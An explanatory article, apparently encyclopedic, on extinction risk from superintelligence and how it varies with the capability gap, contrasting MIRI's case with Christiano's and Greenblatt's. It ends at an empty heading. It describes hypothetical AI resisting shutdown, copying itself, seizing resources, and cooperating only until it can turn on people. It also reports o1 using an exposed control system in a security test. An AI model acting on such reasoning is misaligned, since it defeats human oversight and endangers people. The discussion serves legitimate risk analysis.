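# Extinction risk from superintelligence and the capability gap between humans and AI

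## What the capability gap is and what is being asked

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, including science and strategy. Extinction risk from superintelligence is the possibility that such AI will cause the death of every human. The concern is mostly about misaligned AI, which pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would not endorse. Some researchers argue that a misaligned AI with a large enough lead in capability would kill all humans because they would threaten it, get in its way, or occupy matter and energy it could use. Other researchers accept that AI may become very powerful but dispute that it would kill everyone. Some of them think an AI in control might let humans live. Others think that peace depends on the balance of power between humans and AI, or that the size of the lead is the wrong thing to measure.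 The researchers disagree about how the chance of human extinction changes as the capability gap grows.

### How the idea developed

The modern form of the idea dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. But he also wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that is the subject of much of the later literature.

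In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI would not be docile by default. Sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture on the paper, uses a chess robot as the example. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it would try to stop people from unplugging it. More computing power would let it play more and better chess, so it would break into other machines, copy itself and take resources. People would get hurt even though the robot's goal has nothing to do with them.

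The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided this line of thought into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and people in the debate still use his names for them.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system can use that skill for any end, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, calculating digits of pi or making paperclips. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A dim system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He argues that a highly intelligent being would not necessarily discover what is morally right and act on it. Even if moral facts exist, and move everyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be a superb planner and still lack the faculty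 needed to grasp them. The thesis is about which minds are possible and leaves open which goals developers will actually produce, though Bostrom thinks simple goals would be easier to build in than humanlike values. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, starting from the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals are served by the same means, such as survival, resources and control. An agent cannot pursue its goal if it no longer exists or if someone has rewritten that goal, so it has a reason to prevent both even if it places no value on its own survival. Modest goals do not obviously remove the problem. An AI told to make 32 paperclips could use any amount of spare material to keep checking that it had made exactly 32. Bostrom attaches conditions to the thesis.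 Taking more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do so easily, or that faces rivals as strong as itself. Later researchers have tried to prove formal versions. A remark near the end of Bostrom's paper connects the thesis to the capability gap. An AI that wants digits of pi may cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields more digits, and turn on them once destroying them would yield more. On this account, the AI could turn on people without any change in its goal, because its situation had changed, and the balance of capability is a large part of that situation.

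Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) illustrated these ideas with a comparison that people have repeated ever since. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The fate of humans would likewise depend on a machine that was cleverer than they are. The comparison supports the claim that humans would depend on the machine more strongly than the claim that they would die out, since gorillas are endangered but still alive, and some people work hard to protect them. *Superintelligence* also stresses that humans, unlike gorillas, get to make the first move, because they build the machine.

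In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't say how likely extinction is or how it would happen, which helps explain how so many people could sign it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares addressed both questions in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which sharply divided reviewers. They argue that current training methods do not let developers choose an AI's goals, and that a superintelligence would take the resources people need to live. They say nobody can foresee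 how it would win, just as a person playing the chess program Stockfish can foresee losing but not the moves.

### Advantage, takeover, disempowerment and extinction

Arguments about the subject often slide from one of these to another, and each can happen without at least one of the others.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else, whether or not the holder does so. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, readers disagreed even in hindsight about whether the United States had such a lead just after 1945. One suggested it as a possible case. The United States alone had atomic bombs then, and it did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. Another reader doubted that the lead was decisive, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory,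 army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI gains effectively all power against the will of humans. An example would be a group of AI agents seizing the world's military networks, power grids and data centres and permanently locking out every government. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, excludes cases where AIs acquire their power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the bargain.

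Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they survive. A lasting takeover would cause it, but so could a slow handover in which nobody seizes power and everybody survives. Governments, armies and companies might each pass more decisions to AI because it makes better ones, until no human institution could take those decisions back.

Extinction is the death of every human. A pandemic that killed 99 per cent of people would leave roughly 80 million survivors, so it would not count unless the survivors were then hunted down, including those in bunkers and on remote islands. The wider term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so it could include a world of eight billion people who will never again control their future. A good argument for expecting AI takeover is therefore not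 enough to show that everyone would die.

### What kind of lead

The capability gap is how far AI exceeds humans in the abilities that decide who prevails when the two conflict. The lead could be in reasoning, speed, number of copies or power, and a system can be far ahead in one and behind in another.

*Superintelligence 5*, another set of notes from the reading group, summarises how Bostrom separates the first three. An AI with better reasoning can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans do work that no other animal can. A faster AI does what a person does in less time. Bostrom points out that electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons, though this does not mean that a whole system thinks ten million times faster. An AI gains a lead in numbers by running many copies at once, which is easy with software and impossible with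 people.

None of these converts into another at a fixed rate. A person who could search the internet at ten times normal speed would find a fact ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Large organisations know more than any of their members but often react more slowly. One reader of the notes guessed that the number of scientists grew by three or four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by about as much, so that the extra scientists added almost nothing to the total number of advances. Others answered that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If the first reader is even partly right, a million copies of a good AI researcher could achieve far less than a million times what one copy could.

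Power is different again, because it also depends on weapons, money, access and allies. An AI that reasons better than every living scientist but runs on a sealed computer has very little power. The Spanish conquests in America, which Grace's reading group debated at length, show the opposite case. Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred of their own soldiers. They had better weapons, many local allies and diseases to which they were immune, but they were not cleverer than the people they defeated. An AI could likewise gain power out of proportion to its intelligence, for instance by advising one side in a human war. So the claim that AI is far ahead of humans is not very informative unless it specifies in what respect.

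### The question in three factors

Call the size of the gap *g*, meaning the lead in whatever mix of abilities would decide a conflict. The chance that a takeover at that gap ends in extinction is the product of three probabilities, each of which may change with *g*:

P(extinction through takeover) = P(AI could take over) × P(it tries, given that it could) × P(everyone dies, given that it succeeds)

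"Could" here means that an attempt would succeed, so the formula needs no separate term for failure. The first factor rises with *g* almost by definition. The second depends on motive and might rise or fall. The third might well fall, as Redwood Research suggests that a weaker AI is more likely to kill large numbers of people while taking over because it would find it harder to be sure of winning without doing so.

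An example shows why it helps to keep the factors apart. The numbers are invented and are not estimates of anything.

Narrow gap: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

Wide gap: 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.12

At the wide gap, humans are half as likely to die out after a takeover, but the total risk more than doubles because the chance of a takeover rises from 10 per cent to nearly 48 per cent. People who believe stronger AIs would be more merciful and people who believe they are more dangerous can both accept all these numbers. For the total risk to be no higher at the wide gap than at the narrow one, the chance of extinction after a takeover would have to fall to about 10.5 per cent.

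Each product also describes a single gap, but AI that reaches a wide lead has normally passed through a narrow one first, perhaps quickly, so the world faces both risks. If each stage brings a new chance of a takeover attempt, the same invented numbers give a combined risk of 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.12, or about 0.16, where 0.9 is the chance that no takeover happened at the first stage.

Several routes to extinction fall outside the formula. A state or a terrorist group could have an obedient AI design a pathogen, without any AI taking over. A takeover attempt could fail and still kill everyone. An AI might also be able to destroy humanity without being able to rule it, since domination may be much harder than destruction, as the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* observes. Without seizing power, AI could help start a war between states or gradually weaken the institutions that keep people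 alive. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers any event resulting from AI that kills all or almost all humans. The total risk of extinction from AI is therefore at least as large as the product of the three factors, and some of the additional risk does not require AI to be more capable than humans.

As *g* grows, the risk could keep rising, if a wider lead makes takeover easier and nothing else improves fast enough to compensate. It could also rise and then fall. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that at an enormous gap any attempt is certain to succeed, the chance of an attempt is still 0.5, and the chance that everyone then dies drops to 0.05 because humans no longer pose any threat. The product is 0.025, half the risk at the narrow gap. Or the risk could be unrelated to the gap, either because the chance of an attempt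 stays near zero however capable AI becomes, or because the outcome depends on how people build and use AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, comes close to this last view. It treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and it objects to picturing AI as a separate species.

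## The case that a wide enough gap ends in extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares think that once the gap is wide enough, everyone will almost certainly die. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Yudkowsky also works. An essay for general readers, MIRI's *The Problem*, gives a compact version of their argument, which has four main premises:

1. AI will not stop at human level. Soon after it matches the best humans at everything, it will far surpass them.
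2. A superintelligence will pursue goals.
3. If developers use anything like present methods, those goals will not include human welfare.
4. A superintelligence will be able to act on its goals even if humans resist.

MIRI concludes that a superintelligence would use the Earth in ways that leave no human alive. In *Book Review*, a sympathetic reader of Yudkowsky and Soares's book accepts their version of this claim, that everyone dies, but would say "probably dies".

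The four premises alone don't imply extinction, because an AI with inhuman goals and overwhelming power could leave for another star. MIRI therefore adds three reasons why it would kill people: they would be a threat, a nuisance and a waste of resources.

### Support for the premises

MIRI's favourite evidence that AI won't stop at human level is the board game Go. Within about a year, programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of human games and overtook every human player in three days. Brains also face limits that computers don't. The birth canal restricts the size of a baby's head, but a company that wants ten times the computing power can sometimes connect ten times as many chips. Go is a favourable example because a program can play millions of games against itself and get a clear result each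 time, which few scientific or military problems allow. Still, the argument depends only on AI ending up far ahead, by whatever route. Soares said in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, that a runaway loop of self-improvement is "not central at all" to his view.

By pursuing a goal, MIRI means persistently changing the world to bring about a particular long-term result, which doesn't require feelings. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, keeps finding moves that lead to a win whatever its opponent does. A review in Lawfare explains that Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of behaviour "wanting" in their book. They expect it to come with competence, because anything that completes long and difficult tasks has to keep going when its plans fail.

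*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, by Yudkowsky, describes a security exercise in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A bug in the test kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. The model was still doing the task people had set, so this is better evidence of persistence than of goals of its own. Yudkowsky argues that an easygoing AI would be less useful and less profitable, so some company would build a more driven one. An easygoing AI might also build a hard-working successor to save itself effort.

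The claim that an AI's goals will leave out human welfare rests on how developers make AI. They write a learning procedure that adjusts a huge network of numbers until the network behaves well in training. Nobody picks the network's goals or can reliably read them off afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans still invented birth control, and they ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food that kept them healthy only until they invented junk food.

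On this view, good behaviour in training is weak evidence that an AI cares about people, because an AI with a strange goal that happens to overlap with what its trainers reward would also behave well. Soares argues that the two kinds of AI would behave differently once they could create options they didn't have in training, and a more capable AI can create more such options. MIRI adds that tests can't reproduce the situation that matters most, in which the AI could take over.

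### Ten thousand times human speed

For the claim that a superintelligence could get its way, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. MIRI means this as a minimum. The figure comes from a comparison of hardware in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors switch at least a billion times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Suppose that doing the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another. Then:

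1,000,000,000 ÷ (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

A week at that speed holds 10,000 weeks of thought, or about 190 years.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison only to show what is physically possible. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* objects that one tick of a chip's clock is much shorter than the time the chip needs for any useful computation. On the A100, a chip many companies have used for AI, reading from the L1 cache, a small store of fast memory, takes about 30 ticks. If each of the thousand operations had to wait for one such read, the same arithmetic would give about 330 times human speed, and a little over six years of thought would fit into a week.

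The time physical experiments take could matter more than the exact speed of thought. Suppose a project takes human scientists ten years, nine spent thinking and one waiting for experiments. At 10,000 times human speed, the thinking would take about eight hours, but the experiments would still take a year, so the whole project would go only about ten times faster.

MIRI accepts that experiments would slow the AI down, but expects it to need fewer of them. Designers of space probes can't try several designs a day, as software developers can, so they plan carefully and run simulations first. Every experiment would be slow to an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than a person, so it would plan every project the way people plan space probes. It would also favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which it could test quickly. If it cut the year of experiments to five weeks, it would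 finish the ten-year project about a hundred times faster. To finish a thousand times faster, it would have to complete the experiments in less than four days. Even a hundredfold lead in weapons research might decide a war, but nobody knows how far an AI could reduce its need for experiments, and we can't work that out from the figure of 10,000.

### Humans as a threat

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares grants that humanity alone might have no chance against a superintelligence. People could try to switch it off or destroy its data centres, but he worries more that, having just built one superintelligence, they could build another with different goals. That one could be a serious rival to the first. Soares thinks the first AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch them forever while they try to get round its surveillance.

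This reason is most persuasive when the gap is narrow. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Soares in the comments, agrees with Redwood Research that a weak AI might find mass killing the easiest way to win. But he estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could devote far less than a trillionth of its resources to security and face less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Another commenter pointed out that a very powerful AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person alive.

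People also need advanced chips and a lot of electricity to build a rival, and an AI in control could take those away without killing anyone. So the threat of a rival gives the AI a clear reason to disempower humans, but a much less clear reason to exterminate them. MIRI could answer that a wide gap also reduces the resources needed to kill people. An AI with no objection to killing would kill people if that took even slightly fewer resources than guarding them.

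### Humans as a nuisance

Even an AI with nothing to fear from people might kill them by accident. MIRI expects a superintelligence to expand its factories, machines and energy use very quickly, with machines building more machines. MIRI thinks the heat and waste products from this growth could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

Waste heat is dangerous because it warms the planet. The Earth keeps a steady temperature by radiating away as much energy as it absorbs from the Sun. As DSHR's Blog (2026) explains, energy from sources such as nuclear fusion or fossil fuels adds heat to this balance, and the planet has to become hotter to get rid of it. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that computers also give off waste heat, in proportion to the scale and speed of what they compute.

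Humans use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, which is 6,000 times as much. Waste heat would therefore equal absorbed sunlight after about 12.6 doublings of energy use.

| Doublings | Energy use (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Approximate warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 9 | 10,240 | 9% | 6 °C |
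| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 12 °C |
| 11 | 40,960 | 34% | 22 °C |
| 12 | 81,920 | 68% | 40 °C |
| 13 | 163,840 | 137% | 69 °C |

The warming figures start from an average surface temperature of 15 °C and use the rule that a body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. They leave out feedbacks, such as extra water vapour in the air, which would probably increase the warming. The first nine doublings warm the planet by about 6 °C, and the next three add another 34 °C. On the same assumptions, the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water, which DSHR's Blog calls the "Kelvin Limit", before the fourteenth doubling ended.

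How much time this leaves depends on how fast energy use doubles. If it doubled once a year, waste heat would take more than twelve years to match sunlight. To reach that point in three months, energy use would have to double about once a week. Some microbes multiply much faster than that, so weekly doubling isn't physically absurd, but no human industry has come close. The calculation assumes that the AI starts with all of humanity's present energy supply. Starting with a thousandth of that would add ten doublings. It also assumes that the energy doesn't come from sunlight. Solar panels on the ground mostly produce heat that the sunlight would have produced anyway, although covering all the world's farmland with them would starve people.

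A wider gap increases the risk that an AI's industry makes the Earth unliveable. An AI that is barely ahead of humans still needs human workers, ports and power stations, so it has to protect the climate they depend on. One that is far ahead has its own machines and can double its industry faster, which gives people less time to react. It would also be better at avoiding the damage, for example by building in space, but it would need a reason to do so. Christiano finds death from rapid industrialisation much more plausible than death from the AI enclosing the Sun. He guesses that keeping the Earth liveable would delay the AI by something like a month, which would make very little difference to it in the long run. However, even a few days could matter a great deal if several powerful AIs were fighting each other, and Christiano considers such a conflict the most likely way for humanity to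 die after a takeover.

### Humans as a waste of resources

Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". People also need air, water, food and sunlight, which an AI could put to other uses.

Soares points out that living things store energy, which is why animals eat them. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight supplies in a day. If so, an AI that burned every plant and animal on Earth would gain the energy of about ten days of sunlight, and could do so only once. It would get far more by surrounding the Sun with energy collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. This would leave the Earth to freeze even if the AI had no interest in human bodies.

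A common reply is that space contains so much energy and matter that an AI would have no need of the Earth's. Soares answers that an AI can take both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect. Yudkowsky compares the AI to the billionaire Bernard Arnault. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's 170 billion dollars would be about 77 dollars. Arnault still won't send 77 dollars to a stranger who points out how rich he is, though he might spend it on something he wanted. Yudkowsky thinks that what the owner wants matters far more in such cases than the size of the fortune.

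The resource reason becomes stronger as AI improves, because a more capable AI can find uses for more kinds of matter. Soares says humans keep cows partly because they can't yet rearrange a cow's atoms into something they would like better. Humans would also become less useful alive. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, also from the book's online supplement, gives the example of chess, where a human working with a program now plays worse than the program alone. Horses likewise became less useful when cars arrived.

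An AI might have no use for humans even if its goals sound friendly to them. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, discusses an AI that values symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical and human factories make a lot of wheels, but such an AI could arrange the same atoms far more symmetrically without keeping people around. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of an AI that values truth or beauty.

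### Why holders call the outcome overdetermined

Soares calls human extinction by a superintelligence "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would be enough. Even if humans posed no threat to the AI, they would die if it boiled the oceans, and even if it moved its factories into space, they would die if it then blocked out the Sun. The causes also cover different sizes of gap. An AI slightly ahead of humans might kill them because it feared them, while one far ahead might kill them as a side effect of its projects, which Soares compares to builders killing the ants under a skyscraper.

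In this argument, a superintelligence could cause extinction without hating people. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) found that nearly all serious writers on the subject reject the hostile robots of films and locate the danger in indifference. MIRI's example is the crabgrass on a building site, which builders destroy without disliking it. Saying that machines don't feel anger or don't want to dominate anyone therefore doesn't answer the argument.

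The effects of an AI's indifference to people can grow as the gap widens. People who hold this view sometimes give the impression that the indifference itself grows, but an AI that doesn't care about people at all can't come to care less. Like Bostrom's AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi, such an AI cooperates only while doing so serves its goal. As it gets further ahead, it needs people's work less and their reaction threatens it less, until only concern for people in their own right could protect them.

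That is also why having three reasons strengthens the argument less than it might seem to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reason has an independent 50 per cent chance of leading an indifferent AI to kill everyone. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. Suppose also that there is a 40 per cent chance that the AI cares about people enough to keep them alive. If it does, all three reasons fail together, so the overall chance of extinction is 0.6 × 0.875, or about 53 per cent. Adding more reasons why an indifferent AI would kill everyone could not raise that chance above 60 per cent.

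### The premise that carries most weight

If the gap is wide, the premises that AI has passed human level and that it could win a conflict are true almost by assumption. The premise that a superintelligence will pursue goals is also necessary, because an AI without goals would have no motive to kill anyone. Companies have a commercial incentive to make this premise true, and are deliberately building AI that can carry out long tasks. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, that those goals will leave out human welfare.

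Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* explains why an AI that was "truly indifferent" to humanity would destroy it. When critics objected that an AI might care a little, Soares replied that the post was not meant to rule this out, and that the case for expecting extinction needs a separate argument against that possibility.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up a preference for "free people getting what they want" merely because the idea appears in its training data. If it did, its other preferences would distort the result. People who love nature might still want to get rid of parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. Soares also gives the example of wolves, which humans liked but turned into dogs. The preference could also go wrong if an AI granted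 every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world, or if it decided that nematodes count as people and built a paradise for them because they are the most numerous animals.

This is a good argument that a little care would not give people the future they want, but a weaker one that everyone would die. In several of the outcomes Yudkowsky and Soares describe, people survive, for instance on a small world the AI builds for them or under rules that never change. These would be existential catastrophes, but most would not be extinction. Part of the disagreement is about words, because Soares counts it as death if the AI replaces humanity with an altered copy. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, he and Yudkowsky say they expect superintelligence to just kill everyone, "but only mostly".

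Christiano thinks Soares left out the deciding question, which is whether an AI would prefer, even very slightly, that people survive or die. An AI would gain so few resources by killing people that this preference would matter more.

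## The case that an AI in control might let humans live

Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and Ryan Greenblatt think an AI takeover would be a disaster, but they doubt that it would almost certainly kill everyone. In a 2023 comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. Shulman agreed with nearly all of Christiano's comment. He added that if the claim of near-certain death is false, making it is like telling people that one missed emissions target will soon kill everybody. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, published a numerical estimate in 2025.

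None of them finds this reassuring. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. He said most people could die, and announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team.

Their case compares what an AI would lose by letting people live with how much it might care whether they do.

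### What sparing humans would cost

An AI that kept humans alive would give up some of its eventual resources, mostly because of the delay. In the discussion under Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt suggests that an AI could expand its industry at full speed until it was able to build shelters for everyone, pause while it moved people in, and then resume expanding. He thinks this would probably take less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

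An AI that delays loses some of the galaxies it could have reached, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving out of range of any probe that hasn't yet left. But this happens over billions of years. On the pessimistic assumption that everything the AI could ever reach moved out of range at a steady rate over just one billion years, a month's delay would lose it one part in 12 billion. Greenblatt estimates the loss at well under a billionth, and Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth by killing people.

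How much an AI would have to give up to keep humans alive depends on what it preserves. Greenblatt thinks that keeping the Earth liveable, by building in space instead, would probably delay the AI by less than a year and take something like a billionth of its resources. Keeping people in shelters would take less. "Uploads", computer simulations of people made by scanning their brains, might take the least. He first put them at about a trillionth, though he later said that scanning everyone might take about as long as sheltering them. An AI with a very weak preference for human survival might therefore boil the oceans and keep people alive in shelters.

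An AI would probably lose less by letting humans live if the capability gap were wider. Christiano notes that if AI developed as fast as MIRI expects, sparing humans would delay it by hours or days. People who expect more powerful AI should therefore expect it to lose less by sparing humans.

### The sunlight argument

Yudkowsky's best-known reply is about sunlight. An AI that enclosed the Sun in energy collectors would have to leave a gap for the Earth. From the Sun, the Earth looks like a disc of radius *R*, and sunlight spreads over a sphere whose radius is the distance *d* between them. The share that reaches the Earth is:

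πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² = (6.37 million m ÷ 299 billion m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about 1 part in 2.2 billion, which is how Yudkowsky gets the 77 dollars in his comparison with Bernard Arnault. He aims the comparison only at people who think the size of the solar system would protect the Earth from an AI that didn't care about it, and it succeeds against that argument. If Arnault gave away 77 dollars at a time for random purposes, he would run out of money before he had funded three billion of them, and there are far more possible purposes than that.

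An AI that cared about people would need little energy to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/150,000 of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

Several readers complained that Yudkowsky's post didn't answer Christiano's argument, which is about an AI that might care a little about humans. One of them also pointed out that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare something for people in need would have been right. Another reader noted that Arnault couldn't give 77 dollars to everybody because it would cost him more than 600 billion dollars, whereas the AI would only have to spare one Earth.

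### Caring slightly and spending a slight share

A reader of Redwood Research's notes raised a better objection. Someone who values a peach at 5 dollars and an apple at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than putting 1 per cent of it towards apples. In the same way, an AI could slightly prefer that humans survive and still devote no resources to them, because it would always rather use those resources for something else.

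Call the value the AI places on everything it could ever own 1, and the value it places on human survival *h*. If sparing humans costs a billionth of its resources, and each extra galaxy is worth as much to it as the last, it will spare them only if:

h > 0.000000001

Giving up a billionth of the reachable universe to keep humans alive would be a larger sacrifice than it sounds. If a billion galaxies are within reach, a billionth of them is a whole galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars. An AI that valued the human species only as much as a million stars would let it die rather than give up that much.

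Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring. Some people would give a small share of their money to a cause however rich they became, and an AI that cared in this way would spend a billionth of its resources on humans even after learning how much else it could do with that share. He accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not do this, but humans often care about more than that. He argues that even people who try to maximise total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critic thought this was a quirk of human minds that a superintelligence would be particularly unlikely to share, because it would interfere with so many of its other abilities.

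Neither of them had evidence about superintelligent minds. Still, the objection limits what we can conclude from the small amount of resources needed to keep humans alive. Even a minute share of an AI's resources would be enough, but that doesn't show how likely the AI is to set any aside.

### Where a weak preference could come from

The simplest reason an AI might let humans live is that it has traces of human values. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and that people collectively spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be similarly messy, and there are many ways it could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it, though some of them would be hostile. On the available evidence,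 he could see the chance that an AI cares a little being as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10.

Soares replies that making an AI care a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. In a question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless, published as *Transcript*, Yudkowsky compared this to building a computer that usually runs an old operating system but occasionally runs Windows 11, which still requires a programmer to write all of Windows 11. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly argues that an AI that has picked up some human values is different from one that has all of them at a low weight, and that an AI that behaves well 95 per cent of the time isn't necessarily 95 per cent kind.

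The Windows comparison fits a preference that somebody has to write deliberately. It fits Christiano's argument less well, because he expects care for humans to appear by accident, among many other unplanned preferences. Humans evolved without anyone planning for them to respect the wishes of weaker creatures, yet many do to some extent. One of Greenblatt's critics called this argument a generalisation from a single example, and asked why alignment wouldn't then be fairly easy, since developers would only have to strengthen an existing preference. The challenge is fair, although strengthening a preference without distorting it could be hard even if the weak version arose by accident.

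Soares also concedes more than his slogan suggests. He told Christiano it was moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humans, which he counts as killing them.

An AI might also spare people in exchange for something from another party. If it expected to meet aliens in space, it could keep humans alive in case some of the aliens wanted them. Greenblatt also considers "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each work out what the other would agree to and keep their side of the bargain. The other party might be a distant civilisation, or humans in another branch of the universe, if quantum physics produces such branches. Those humans would have kept control of their own AI and would use some of their resources to reward AIs that spared people elsewhere. Greenblatt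 guessed that about 60 per cent of his hope that an AI would have a weak preference for sparing humans comes from trade, and about 40 per cent from the AI caring about humans in their own right.

This argument has obvious weaknesses: the AI would have to care about what it received in such a trade, and the buyers might not want humans to live freely. One commenter compared the problem to Pascal's wager with many gods who all want different things. Some buyers might prefer frozen copies to living people, or a zoo to a free society. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something people would find as bad as death. Another reader thought that if humanity loses here, it probably loses in most other branches too, which would leave the survivors little to bargain with. That reader put the chance of an AI having any of these reasons to spare people at no more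 than 10 to 15 per cent, and attributed most of that to trade with aliens.

Finally, an AI might spare humans because it doubts that its victory is real. Christiano suggests that a civilisation that cares about its own survival could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has beaten its makers, and reward it if it treats them kindly. An AI that had really won might then wonder whether it was being tested. If it thought there was a one-in-a-million chance of a test, and the reward was worth a thousandth of what it would gain from a real victory, the expected reward would be a billionth of that gain. Greenblatt thinks sparing humans would reduce the AI's gain by about that fraction at most.

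The weakness is that somebody else could run simulations that reward the opposite behaviour, and the AI would have to guess which kind was more common. Soares said a related theory, that an AI would cooperate because similar minds elsewhere would reason the same way, looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he examined it. Greenblatt takes these ideas more seriously but says it would be insane to depend on them.

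### What could defeat a weak preference

An AI might care enough to spend a billionth of its resources on people and still let them die. Redwood Research's notes give three ways this could happen.

The AI might be impatient. If it valued everything 10 per cent less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.9 per cent of what it wanted through a month's delay, nearly nine million times as much as a loss of one billionth. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to take over, since much of the value might be gone by the time it had won. It would also be more willing to accept a deal with humans.

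Even a patient AI could fall far behind a rival if it took time to spare people. If two AIs were each doubling their industry every week and one paused for 30 days to shelter people, the other would end up almost 20 times its size. The two might agree to pause together, but if they couldn't trust each other, neither could pause without risking falling behind. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, that largely removes what Christiano considers the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover.

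Finally, an AI willing to spare humans might never get round to it. Human organisations are bad at carrying out small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work. An AI in the middle of an enormous industrial expansion might be better at this, and Greenblatt thinks such neglect is possible but unlikely.

### Greenblatt's estimate

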